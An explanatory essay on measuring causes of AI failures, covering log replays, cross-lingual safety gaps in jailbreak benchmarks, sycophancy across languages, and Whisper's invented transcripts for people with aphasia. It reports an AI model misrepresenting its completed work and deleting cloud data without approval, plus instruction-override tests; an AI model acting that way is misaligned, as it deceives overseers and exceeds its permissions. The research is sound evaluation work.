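
An analyst comparing languages should run the same check in each one. Suppose the logged failure rates are 5% in English and 8% in Swahili, but replaying the unedited messages gives 5% in both. The replay must lack whatever makes the Swahili sessions fail more often, such as a router that operates only in the live product. Translating the messages in this replay would show no effect of language, but the analyst couldn't conclude anything about the live product from that result.

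OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 replays the same conversations with both the old and the new model, so errors in the set-up affect both and should partly cancel. Both models answer every query, which also avoids the bias from routers that send harder queries to one model. The system card predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. The test had a 10% significance level and no correction for multiple comparisons, so about one in ten unchanged behaviours would appear to change.

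The same system card reports a replay of coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than the older model did. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. On its own, that increase could have meant that staff were giving the new model riskier tasks. The model itself is a much better explanation because the replay started both models from the same points.

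Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so OpenAI has another model imitate the agent's tool responses. When a grader had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the imitation 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### When the outcome depends on the user

A grader scores the replies in these replays, but some outcomes depend on who receives the reply. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, work out how to combine replays with scores from real users. In their setting, users choose a model, and something unrecorded about them influences both the choice and the score. For example, a reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for brevity and then rate its summaries highly.

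They combine three sources of data. The log is large but confounded. A small experiment assigns models at random and records users' scores. A simulator, which is a replay under another name, runs any of the models on a stored context and returns an output without a score. Their theorem says that the experiment and the simulator together reveal how well each model would do, under five assumptions:

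- **A1.** In the experiment, chance decides which model each user gets.
- **A2.** The simulator produces each output as often as the deployed model would, and only outputs that could also occur in the experiment.
- **A3.** The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and the same user in the same context would on average give an output the same score, whoever chose the model.
- **A4.** Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's unrecorded characteristics don't influence the output.
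- **A5.** The experiment's contexts come from the same population as those to which the conclusion will apply.

The causal graph also assumes that the choice of model affects the score only through the output. A user who gives higher marks to a famous brand would violate this.

Let r(x, m) be the average score in the experiment for output m in context x. Then

value of model a in context x = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that the simulator produces for model a

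and the overall value of the model is the average of this over all contexts.

Because of A1 and A4, we can't infer anything about the user's unrecorded characteristics from the model or the output in the experiment, so the people who score a given output are a fair sample of users in that context. By A3, their scores would also apply if the company gave everyone the same model. A2 gives the frequency of each output, and A5 lets us average over contexts.

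Suppose half of all readers are impatient and half are thorough, and they score summaries as follows.

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient readers | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Thorough readers | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average in the experiment | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Model A writes a short summary 80% of the time and model B 20% of the time. The formula gives A a value of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68 and B 0.62. But if 90% of impatient readers choose A and 90% of thorough readers choose B, the average scores in the log are 0.76 for A and 0.78 for B, so B looks better even though it is the worse model. Using logged scores in the formula instead of the experiment's wouldn't solve this, because impatient readers receive 74% of the short summaries in the log, which raises the average score of a short summary from 0.70 to 0.80.

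The simulator is less essential than the theorem suggests. For models in the experiment, randomisation alone makes a comparison of average scores valid. The simulator lets the analyst learn more from a small experiment, because a score for one short summary is then evidence about every model that writes similar ones.

The comparison is valid without the log, but the log can make the estimates more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods that use the log to different degrees, from ignoring it to relying on it entirely. In one benchmark, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles and an AI grader scored the summaries. The researchers invented four types of reader with different priorities and simulated logs and experiments from the stored scores. Each method then recommended a system for each new article. The table gives the average score lost by not choosing the best system.

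| Logged cases | Randomised cases | Experiment only | Best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised cases but not when there were 200. The differences are small, though. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its loss with 20 randomised cases fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew, presumably by chance. That drop is larger than the gap between the two methods in three of the four rows.

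Across the 48 settings of this benchmark, a method that pools the log and the experiment ranked first on average, and the method that uses only logged scores ranked second. The artificial confounding therefore did little to worsen the recommendations. In a second benchmark, on software repairs, the best method depended on how much the score rewarded a working repair rather than a small and focused one. Neither benchmark tests the theorem directly, and Jin and Syrgkanis still recommend a live randomised trial before any deployment decision.

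### From the choice of model to a trait of the user

The simulator is still useful when the suspected cause is the user's language rather than the model. But language is part of the context, so the analyst has to separate it from the rest of the message, and can try to do so by translating the message.

The experiment is harder to adapt because a company can't randomly assign people to speak Swahili. It doesn't need to for many safety failures, because a grader can score the reply without knowing anything about the user. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, are dangerous whoever asked for them. Other failures depend on the reader, such as advice to skip a meal, which might harm only someone with diabetes or an eating disorder.

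In those cases the company could randomise the language the model works in. It could translate the messages of a random half of its Swahili users into English before the model receives them, and translate the replies back. All the users would still write and read Swahili, so comparing the two halves would measure the effect of the model working in Swahili instead of English, although translation errors would also affect the result.

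Conversations with several turns break A4. The user's second message depends on the model's first reply and on unrecorded characteristics of the user, so those characteristics influence everything the model writes afterwards. Treating the earlier conversation as context doesn't solve this, because the model helped produce that conversation, which makes it a mediator.

In the earlier example, misunderstandings made Swahili sessions long, which added 4.5 percentage points to their failure rate. If an analyst translated these long sessions and replayed only the last reply, the original and translated versions would both fail 10% of the time, like any long session, so the replay would show no effect of language. Replaying only the opening message would also miss the effect, because the failures happen later.

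Simulated users, whose messages respond to what the model writes, are one possible remedy. OpenAI uses them to test its models on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't describe ordinary use. Comparing languages is harder still, because the simulated user is also a language model. If it writes less natural Swahili than English, the results will mix its weaknesses with the chatbot's. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their predictions, but they were predicting overall rates for a new model, not gaps between groups.

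The randomised translation experiment avoids the problem if the company assigns whole sessions and compares how they end, because longer conversations are then part of the measured effect.

### Separating language, translation, requests and grading

Translating Swahili messages into English for a replay changes more than the language. A translator may correct spelling mistakes, replace slang with formal words or drop a local reference. The model that grades the replies may also make more mistakes in Swahili than in English. A factorial design, which tests every combination of several factors, can separate these explanations.

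The researcher takes one set of requests that users wrote in English and another that users wrote in Swahili, and translates each set into the other language. The chatbot answers all four sets, and both people and a model grade the replies. The failure rates might look like this.

| Requests | Human graders | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| English users', original English | 4% | 5% |
| English users', translated into Swahili | 8% | 13% |
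| Swahili users', original Swahili | 9% | 14% |
| Swahili users', translated into English | 7% | 8% |

A company that graded its logs with the model would see 14% in Swahili and 5% in English. The following comparisons divide this 9-point gap into parts.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Average of Swahili minus English for the same requests, graded by people: (8 − 4) and (9 − 7) | 3 points |
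| Translation | Half the difference between those two results: (4 − 2) / 2 | 1 point |
| What users ask for | Average for Swahili users' requests minus average for English users' requests, graded by people: 8 − 6 | 2 points |
| Grading | The model's excess over people in Swahili minus its excess in English: 5 − 1 | 4 points |

The effects of language, requests and grading add up to the 9-point gap in the log. Translation contributes nothing to that gap, since users wrote both sets of messages themselves, but it affects replays. If the company had only translated its Swahili messages into English and used the model grader, it would have found a gap of 14 − 8 = 6 points and concluded that language had twice its real effect. Translating English messages into Swahili would have given 8 points.

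The human graders are necessary because replaying more requests can't correct a biased grader. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a judge model that prefers long replies. To estimate the language effect to within 1.5 points, people would need to grade about 1,100 replies in each row, or somewhat fewer if the two versions of a request tend to fail together.

Graders in the name-swapping study didn't know which name had been used, but anyone who reads a reply can tell what language it is in. Translating all the replies into one language would hide the original language, but could also change their meaning. A partial solution is to have bilingual graders label some replies in both the original and the translation, and count how often the label changes.

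The calculation also assumes that translation has the same effect in both directions. If translating into Swahili adds 3 points to the failure rate and translating into English adds 1, the estimate for language will be 1 point too high. The researcher can't detect this from the four rows and needs another condition. For example, bilingual writers could compose each request in both languages from a short description, without translating, though they may write more carefully than real users.

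Careful writing matters because models can behave differently when a message looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the cases in each conventional test set. Those replays used messages as people had written them, so the model may label edited messages as tests more often. If a stiff English translation of a Swahili message makes the model more cautious, the model will appear safer in English for a reason unrelated to the language. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes a tool that scores how realistic a prompt looks to a model and rewrites it to look more like real use while keeping its meaning. Comparing these scores across the four rows would show whether the translations look more artificial than the originals.

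### Access to the logs

Privacy rules limit which conversations a company can replay. OpenAI's study included only ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If Swahili speakers are more likely than English speakers to use temporary chats for sensitive questions, a replay will miss more of their risky messages. Removing personal details can also delete the names and places a model uses to infer the writer's traits, which may include the trait under study. OpenAI also says its replays were too few to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

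Outside researchers usually have no access to private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons. These figures are for rates across all users, and estimates would be less reliable for a group with few conversations in the public data.

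## Language and the safety gap between English and other languages

The cross-lingual safety gap is the difference in unsafe responses to the same request in different languages. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups found that chatbots gave more unsafe answers in low-resource languages, which have little training data, than in English. One group, Deng and colleagues, published MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) summarises the MultiJail result as about three times as many unsafe answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

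These tests used the same requests in every language, so differences in what people ask for can't explain the gap. Bad translations, biased graders and misunderstood requests could still explain it, and a single failure rate for each language isn't enough to tell these causes apart from a weakness in the model's safety.

### Dividing a failure into parts

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the explanations with item response theory. Exam boards use this method to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the pupils are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe reply is a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is

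P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a safe reply, and a score of 3 gives 95%.

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model robustness: how reliably the model replies safely | Model |
| δ | How much more or less robust the model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
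| β | Prompt hardness: how difficult the request is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | Language difficulty: how much harder the language makes every prompt | Language |
| τ | Prompt-specific gap: the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from less robust ones | Prompt |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

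Suppose a model has a θ of 1.5 and a prompt has a β of −1.5 and an α of 1. In English the score is 3, so 5% of replies are unsafe. If γ is 0.3 for Swahili and the model's δ is −0.2, the score falls to 2.5 and 8% of replies are unsafe. If the prompt also has a τ of 2 in Swahili, the score falls to 0.5 and 38% are unsafe.

The replies alone can't determine all these values. If γ for Swahili rises by 1 and τ falls by 1 for every Swahili prompt, the equation predicts exactly the same replies. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchors, prompts that seemed to behave the same way in every language. They first excluded prompts that got safe replies less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, since these provide little information. For each remaining prompt, they used a standard statistic, Lord's chi-squared, to measure how differently it behaved in English and in each other language,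 and they kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. Their fit holds τ close to zero for the anchors. For the other 275 prompts, it shrinks most values of τ towards zero but allows large ones where the data support them.

Choosing anchors from the same data is somewhat circular, so they tested the procedure on simulated replies. When half the prompts had a gap, split evenly between easier and harder in the other language, only 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When every gap ran in the same direction, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking anchors at random. With the mix of directions they had estimated from the real data, 27% were wrong. A language that lacked safety training would probably make most prompts harder, which is closer to the case where every gap runs in the same direction.

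Anchors also don't resolve a second ambiguity. Adding 1 to γ for Swahili and 1 to every model's δ for Swahili leaves the predictions unchanged too. We therefore can't tell from the replies whether Swahili is a hard language or all the models are weak in it. Only the prior assumptions built into the fit separate these two explanations.

### Models that failed most in English

The study tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them small or fast versions. Each model ran at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million replies, which GPT-5.2 graded.

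The failure rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Results from the same model at different settings aren't independent, but counting each model once gives a similar share, six of 16.

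English was also the least safe language when Zhang and colleagues pooled all the configurations, but that ranking depends on which models they included. Grok supplied about a quarter of the replies and had by far the highest failure rates. Grok alone adds about 2.5 percentage points to the pooled difference between English and Bengali.

They repeated the analysis on XSafety, another set of harmful prompts, and again found 22 configurations that failed most in English, this time out of 53. These included eight GPT configurations, up from none on MultiJail, and eight fewer Grok configurations. The GPT increase may have occurred because XSafety doesn't include Swahili or Javanese, the languages in which GPT models often did worst on MultiJail.

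### Comprehension, translation and culture

Because a confused reply can be mistaken for a safe one, Zhang and colleagues used another model to check Grok's replies for signs of incomprehension, such as asking for a translation. It found them in 4.0% of replies in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and less than 1% in Bengali and English. Excluding these replies changed each failure rate by less than a percentage point, and the rate in English remained at least 6 points higher than in the other three languages. But the check counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so it would have missed cases in which Grok recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest.

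Automated scores of translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ (a correlation of about −0.10). Native speakers' ratings of all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali were even less correlated with τ (−0.01).

The 1% figure applies only to this set of translations. The native speakers rated 89% of them good or excellent, so quality varied too little to explain much. A test with worse translations could give a much higher figure.

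Bad translations produced some of the largest gaps. Six of the 50 largest involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, for instance, a request about stealing a car had become one about warming it up, and the grader labelled more than half of the replies unsafe.

Seven of the 15 largest gaps come from the same request, each in a different language. Because τ measures the distance from English, models may recognise the English wording unusually easily, rather than all seven translations having failed. The repeated request also affects the broader conclusion by Zhang and colleagues that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, the average for theft is 4.0, the highest of any category, but without those seven cases it would be about 2.1, lower than most other categories.

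To look for cultural causes, native speakers examined 30 prompts that had large gaps despite perfect translations. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some prompts mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers, which mean less to a reader in Bengali. In five of the 12, the request seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone to the native speaker, even though the meaning was the same. Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible but unconfirmed contributor. The speakers didn't label any prompts with small gaps for comparison, and 12 mismatches in 30 may be normal for a set of prompts written in English and full of American references.

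### Why a residual is not yet a cause

The prompt-specific gap is a residual, so it contains everything the other terms don't capture. Besides translation and culture, that could include a topic missing from the safety training, an odd English original or a grading error. When three different models graded the same replies, they disagreed on 18% of those with the 100 largest gaps (counting gaps in either direction) and on 10% of the rest. Ruling out translation as the main source of τ therefore doesn't establish culture, or anything else, as the source.

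The study's prediction tests illustrate the problem. Zhang and colleagues left out a random fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. They measured success as the probability of ranking a randomly chosen safe reply as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Including τ raised this probability from 0.887 to 0.939. When they left out a whole language instead, it was 0.875 with or without τ, because an analyst can't know what is left over in a language before seeing the results for it. Knowing the cause, for example which topics lacked safety training in that language, could help predict the failures in advance.

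Explaining a large τ requires an experiment. Researchers could correct the Bengali car request, or replace the FBI with a local police force, and run the prompts again. If the change closed a prompt's gap, they would have found a cause of that gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related study, in which developers would train a model on the prompts with the largest gaps and see what changes.

### Evidence of a real deficit

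GPT and Claude models were generally less robust outside English, consistent with the older finding, although Grok showed the reverse in the same study. Every family received the same translations and had the same grader, so a bad translation or a strict grader can't by itself explain why GPT and Grok show opposite patterns. The grader, GPT-5.2, might have treated GPT models differently, but that would explain the pattern only if the difference was larger in some languages than in others. The GPT models' deficit outside English was small in absolute terms, since the GPT configurations gave unsafe replies to only 4.2% to 6.6% of prompts across all languages.

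Some older open models had a larger deficit. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 20.2% of MultiJail prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 8.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Its Swahili was especially poor, and the two graders compared earlier labelled only about a third of its Swahili replies as safe. The rest were unsafe or invalid, meaning they were garbled, irrelevant or showed no understanding of the prompt.

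Another model in that study, Qwen3-8B, gave invalid replies to 87% of Swahili prompts, so at most 13% of its replies could be unsafe. Further training reduced its invalid replies in Swahili and Javanese, and its unsafe replies increased correspondingly. A low rate of unsafe replies in Swahili may therefore mean only that a model handles the language too poorly to give harmful answers.

Human graders also found a gap between English and other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the government institutes' earlier exercise on chatbots, in which Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. On average, graders judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages, including Mandarin and Japanese as well as low-resource languages, scored slightly below English, by no more than about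 10 to 15%.

The Korean results are the clearest. Among attempts to override the models' instructions, the Korean institute found 127 cases in which the Korean and English replies really differed. The model failed only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29, a much bigger imbalance than chance would produce. The institute attributed 19 further apparent failures in Korean to inconsistent marking.

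By contrast, the Canadian institute found no significant difference between Cantonese and English. But its Cantonese test covered only privacy, other sensitive information and intellectual property. Across the exercise, safeguards were generally strongest on intellectual property and weakest against attempts to override instructions. The difference between the Korean and Cantonese results could therefore come from the kind of request rather than the language.

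On privacy, English did worse than some other languages. Its share of acceptable replies was about 8 points below the best other language's for one model and about 14 points below for the other. The best of up to nine results is usually good partly by luck, so this comparison exaggerates English's weakness. The exercise also used only one run per language.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied a different failure, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They translated 4,950 prompts into each of 38 languages and wrote two replies to each prompt, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't. They measured which reply each of six open models assigned a higher probability per token. The table shows how often the models favored the reply that agreed.

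| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model agreed more often in languages almost absent from training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource ones. Mistral's agreement rate rose from 28% to 57%. But a model that understood nothing and chose at random would agree 50% of the time, so most of Mistral's increase could come from poorer comprehension rather than more sycophancy.

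The gap was also about the same across topics. For Mistral it was 28.8 points on safety-critical topics, such as illegal activities, and 29.0 on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages. A model that couldn't read the prompts would produce the same pattern. Several models reached rates above 70% on safety-critical topics in languages like Khmer and Lao, which guessing doesn't explain, but a model could also prefer a reply for its wording. Testing the models on simple factual questions with two ready-made answers would show how much of each language they understood.

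*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts that native speakers had translated into 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. All 12 versions of a prompt received the same label in only 12.8% of cases. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because 12 labels have many opportunities to differ. If each one independently matched the usual label for that prompt about 84% of the time, all 12 would match in roughly 13% of cases. The labels also overlap, because the grader's instructions count an appropriate refusal as safe but also include a separate label for refusals. Running each prompt 12 times in one language would show how much the labels differ without any change of language.

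### Uneven safety training

If the deficit is real, an obvious possible cause is that developers do most of their safety training in English. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that such training often improved models more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. The audit of training data described earlier found no native material on self-harm in Hausa or Swahili, which also fits this explanation.

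Sarvam-M seems to support this explanation too. Its developers built it for Indian languages, and in Shah and colleagues' test it was no more sycophantic in low-resource languages, many of them Indian, than in high-resource ones, but its sycophancy rate rose by 36 points in languages outside its training. However, Sarvam-M has a specialised tokeniser as well as specialised training data, so the comparison can't show which matters.

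The distillation paper is more informative because it changed the training of a given model. Its researchers trained several models on about 28,000 replies that OpenAI's o1-mini had given to harmful prompts in ten languages, not including Swahili or Javanese. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies still fell by about 3 percentage points in those two languages, while Qwen3-8B's rose. Llama-3-8B's drop amounts to only about ten replies in each language and could be chance. The type of reply also mattered. When the researchers removed careful discussions of sensitive subjects from the training data and kept only simple refusals, Llama-3-8B's failure rate across all languages was 5.9%, compared with 12.5% before this training and 13.9% after training on the full set.

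So safety training also affects behavior in languages it doesn't use, and those effects depend on the model and the content of the training. That still doesn't explain the original gap. A developer could test this directly by giving one copy of a model extra safety training in Swahili and another copy the same material in English, then comparing how much the gap shrinks.

### Tokenisation

Shah and colleagues put much of the blame on tokenisers that split some languages into many small fragments. They measured this as the average number of tokens per word, which correlated strongly with sycophancy in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. They call the results for Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 "causal evidence", but these results come from comparing models that differ in more than their tokenisers.

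Their measure is also flawed because it counts any text between two spaces as a word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese normally don't put spaces between words, so a whole phrase can count as one. That inflates the number of tokens per word in some of the languages where the models did worst, and would produce some correlation even if fragmentation did no harm.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested a simpler possibility, that tokenisers don't recognise some of the characters. They ran 5,000 translated prompts through the IndicBERT and XLM-R tokenisers and found no unknown tokens in any of the 12 languages. But they didn't run this check on the tokenisers of the ten models whose safety they had tested. Counting unknown tokens also can't show whether a tokeniser that recognises every character still cuts words into unhelpful pieces.

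Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between τ and the ratio of tokens in a translated prompt to tokens in its English version. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, because if a tokeniser handled all Swahili text badly, the damage would appear mainly in γ or δ, which apply to the whole language. The correlation with τ mostly tests whether unusually fragmented prompts do worse than other prompts in the same language. Zhang and colleagues also used OpenAI's tokeniser to count tokens for all five families, although other companies' models divide text differently.

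Isolating the effect of the tokeniser would require training two models on the same text, with the same safety training, but with different tokenisers.

### Internal representations of refusal

Ifebi and colleagues examined the internals of three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, to find where refusal fails. They took 385 harmful requests, wrote a harmless counterpart with similar wording for each, and translated all of them into 17 other languages. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether a request was harmful.

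They also calculated a refusal direction for each model by subtracting the average representation of English requests the model answered from the average for those it refused. The further a representation extends in this direction, the stronger the signal to refuse.

In languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the probes could still detect harmful requests, but the refusal signal was often too weak. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the models' later layers. The models may therefore fail in two ways, representing the harm without acting on it in the first group of languages and barely representing it in the second.

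The outcome measure probably overstates the deficit. Ifebi and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe unless their grader classified it as a refusal, so an irrelevant answer counts as a failure. By this measure, Llama failed on 100% of harmful requests in Yoruba. They excluded very short replies and replies in the wrong language, but a fluent reply to a misunderstood question would still count as unsafe.

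Poor translation could also make a probe fail, however well the model understood the language. Google Translate produced all the translations, and a poor one may lose the few words that distinguish a harmful request from its harmless counterpart. In Llama and Aya, languages with a stronger signal of harm tended to have a weaker signal to refuse, while in Qwen they tended to have a stronger one. A single mechanism doesn't easily explain this difference between the models.

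Ifebi and colleagues describe the link between these representations and the models' behaviour as correlational. To test whether it is causal, they propose activation patching, a kind of replay in which researchers keep the message the same, copy part of the model's internal state from another run, and see whether the reply changes. If a model answered a harmful Swahili request but refused it after receiving part of the internal state from the English run, the weak signal would be a cause of the failure. It could still be a mediator, because missing safety training or fragmented text might have weakened the signal.

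## User groups and domains mistaken for causes

Analysts also sort failures by user group and domain. A difference in failure rates between these groups can be real even if the mechanism behind it isn't specific to any of them.

### Speech recognition and aphasia

OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper is usually accurate, but it sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens to people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it harder to speak. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, through Whisper. The recordings came from interviews in which 437 people with and without aphasia responded to similar questions, so subject matter is unlikely to explain much of any difference between the groups.

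Researchers ran recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper twice, then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the speaker had said. Whisper had invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The gap was slightly larger, 1.82% against 1.16%, among recordings matched on the speakers' age, education and other demographic traits. In one case, after a speaker said that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" About 38% of the invented passages were potentially harmful, such as those describing violence or illnesses.

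Koenecke and colleagues suspected that silence in the recordings led Whisper to invent text. People with aphasia pause for longer, and their recordings averaged 41% without detectable speech, compared with 15% in the other group. If Whisper produces text from background noise, more silence gives it more opportunities to do so.

The paper's data only partly support silence as the explanation. Within each group, recordings with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% without). In the main regression, the difference in silence between the groups would raise the odds of invented text for people with aphasia by about 28%. But they also said fewer words per recording, 12 instead of 16, which would lower the odds by about 20% and nearly cancel that increase. In the same regression, aphasia is still associated with 44%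 higher odds, close to the raw gap of 42%, although the estimate falls just short of statistical significance.

The researchers also matched recordings on the share of silence and the speed of speech, as well as on demographics. Among the 2,352 recordings that remained, the gap grew to about 2% against 0.6%. (The paper prints these figures as 0.02% and 0.006%, but 0.02% of 2,352 recordings is less than one recording, so the figures must be proportions.) Silence can't be the whole explanation unless its length or position matters as well as its share. Recordings of people with aphasia were about twice as long on average, and two recordings with the same share of silence can contain very different amounts of it.

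### Silence without a speaker

In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) later tested Whisper large-v3 on audio that contained no speech. The model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. None of the clips had a speaker with aphasia, so aphasia isn't necessary for the model to hallucinate.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal representation of the audio. For large-v3, this cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

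Zolkepli's data also allow a small test of whether silence around speech causes errors. He took 6,267 short phrases spoken by synthetic voices and added two seconds of room noise before and after each one. The share of large-v3's transcripts that were more than twice as long as the phrase rose from 0.2% to 0.4%. It also rose slightly in two other versions of Whisper. These increases are tiny, but the original gap was also only half a percentage point.

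The same fault can look like a problem with particular domains. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for clips in which large-v3 repeated itself at length or produced words where a separate detector found no speech.

| Collection | Kind of recording | Clips with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube, much background noise | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
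| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both contain YouTube recordings, but Whisper's failure rate on GigaSpeech is less than a hundredth of its rate on AudioSet. Zolkepli attributes GigaSpeech's low rate to the way its creators cut out the parts without speech. An analyst comparing only the first and last rows would miss this difference and might conclude that Whisper can't handle YouTube.

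Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings on which Whisper had invented text through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and found no comparable inventions. This shows that the speech alone doesn't cause the failure. It is weaker evidence that the other systems are better, because the researchers chose these recordings because Whisper had failed on them. Similarly, when Zolkepli collected clips on which large-v3 got stuck in a loop, the closely related turbo version looped on only 17.2% of them. A fair comparison of systems needs recordings chosen without looking at any system's output.

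### Unequal harm from a general fault

Even if silence explained the entire gap, Whisper would still invent more text for people with aphasia, because they pause more. The pauses would be a mediator, and the total effect of aphasia would be real. An engineer can fix the fault without studying aphasia, but a hospital should care about the total effect on its patients. Fortune (2024) reported that hospitals were using Whisper to transcribe appointments despite OpenAI's advice against using it where errors could affect important decisions.

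A general fix may also help some groups less than others. By December 2023, after updates to Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Nine of the 12 were of people with aphasia, who had made up only about half of the 187. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of the model, produced no harmful inventions on the problem recordings but got stuck in loops on ten of them.

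Training a model to invent less speech can make it miss more real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, produced words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's clips of room noise. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and it returned nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. For a person who pauses often and repeats words, this model's transcripts might contain fewer invented sentences but omit more of what the person said.

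Zolkepli addressed this by training on both silence and recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model produced words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. It still produced words for 47.8% of real recordings without speech, down from 99.9%. The matched comparison suggests that silence isn't the only cause of the gap for people with aphasia, so a team would have to test the model on recordings of people with aphasia to know whether this training narrows the gap.

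### Distress and heavy chatbot use

It is often unclear whether chatbots harm vulnerable people or vulnerable people use them more. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The E-value is between 1.5 and 1.9, depending on how common depression was, so a fairly weak confounder could explain the association.

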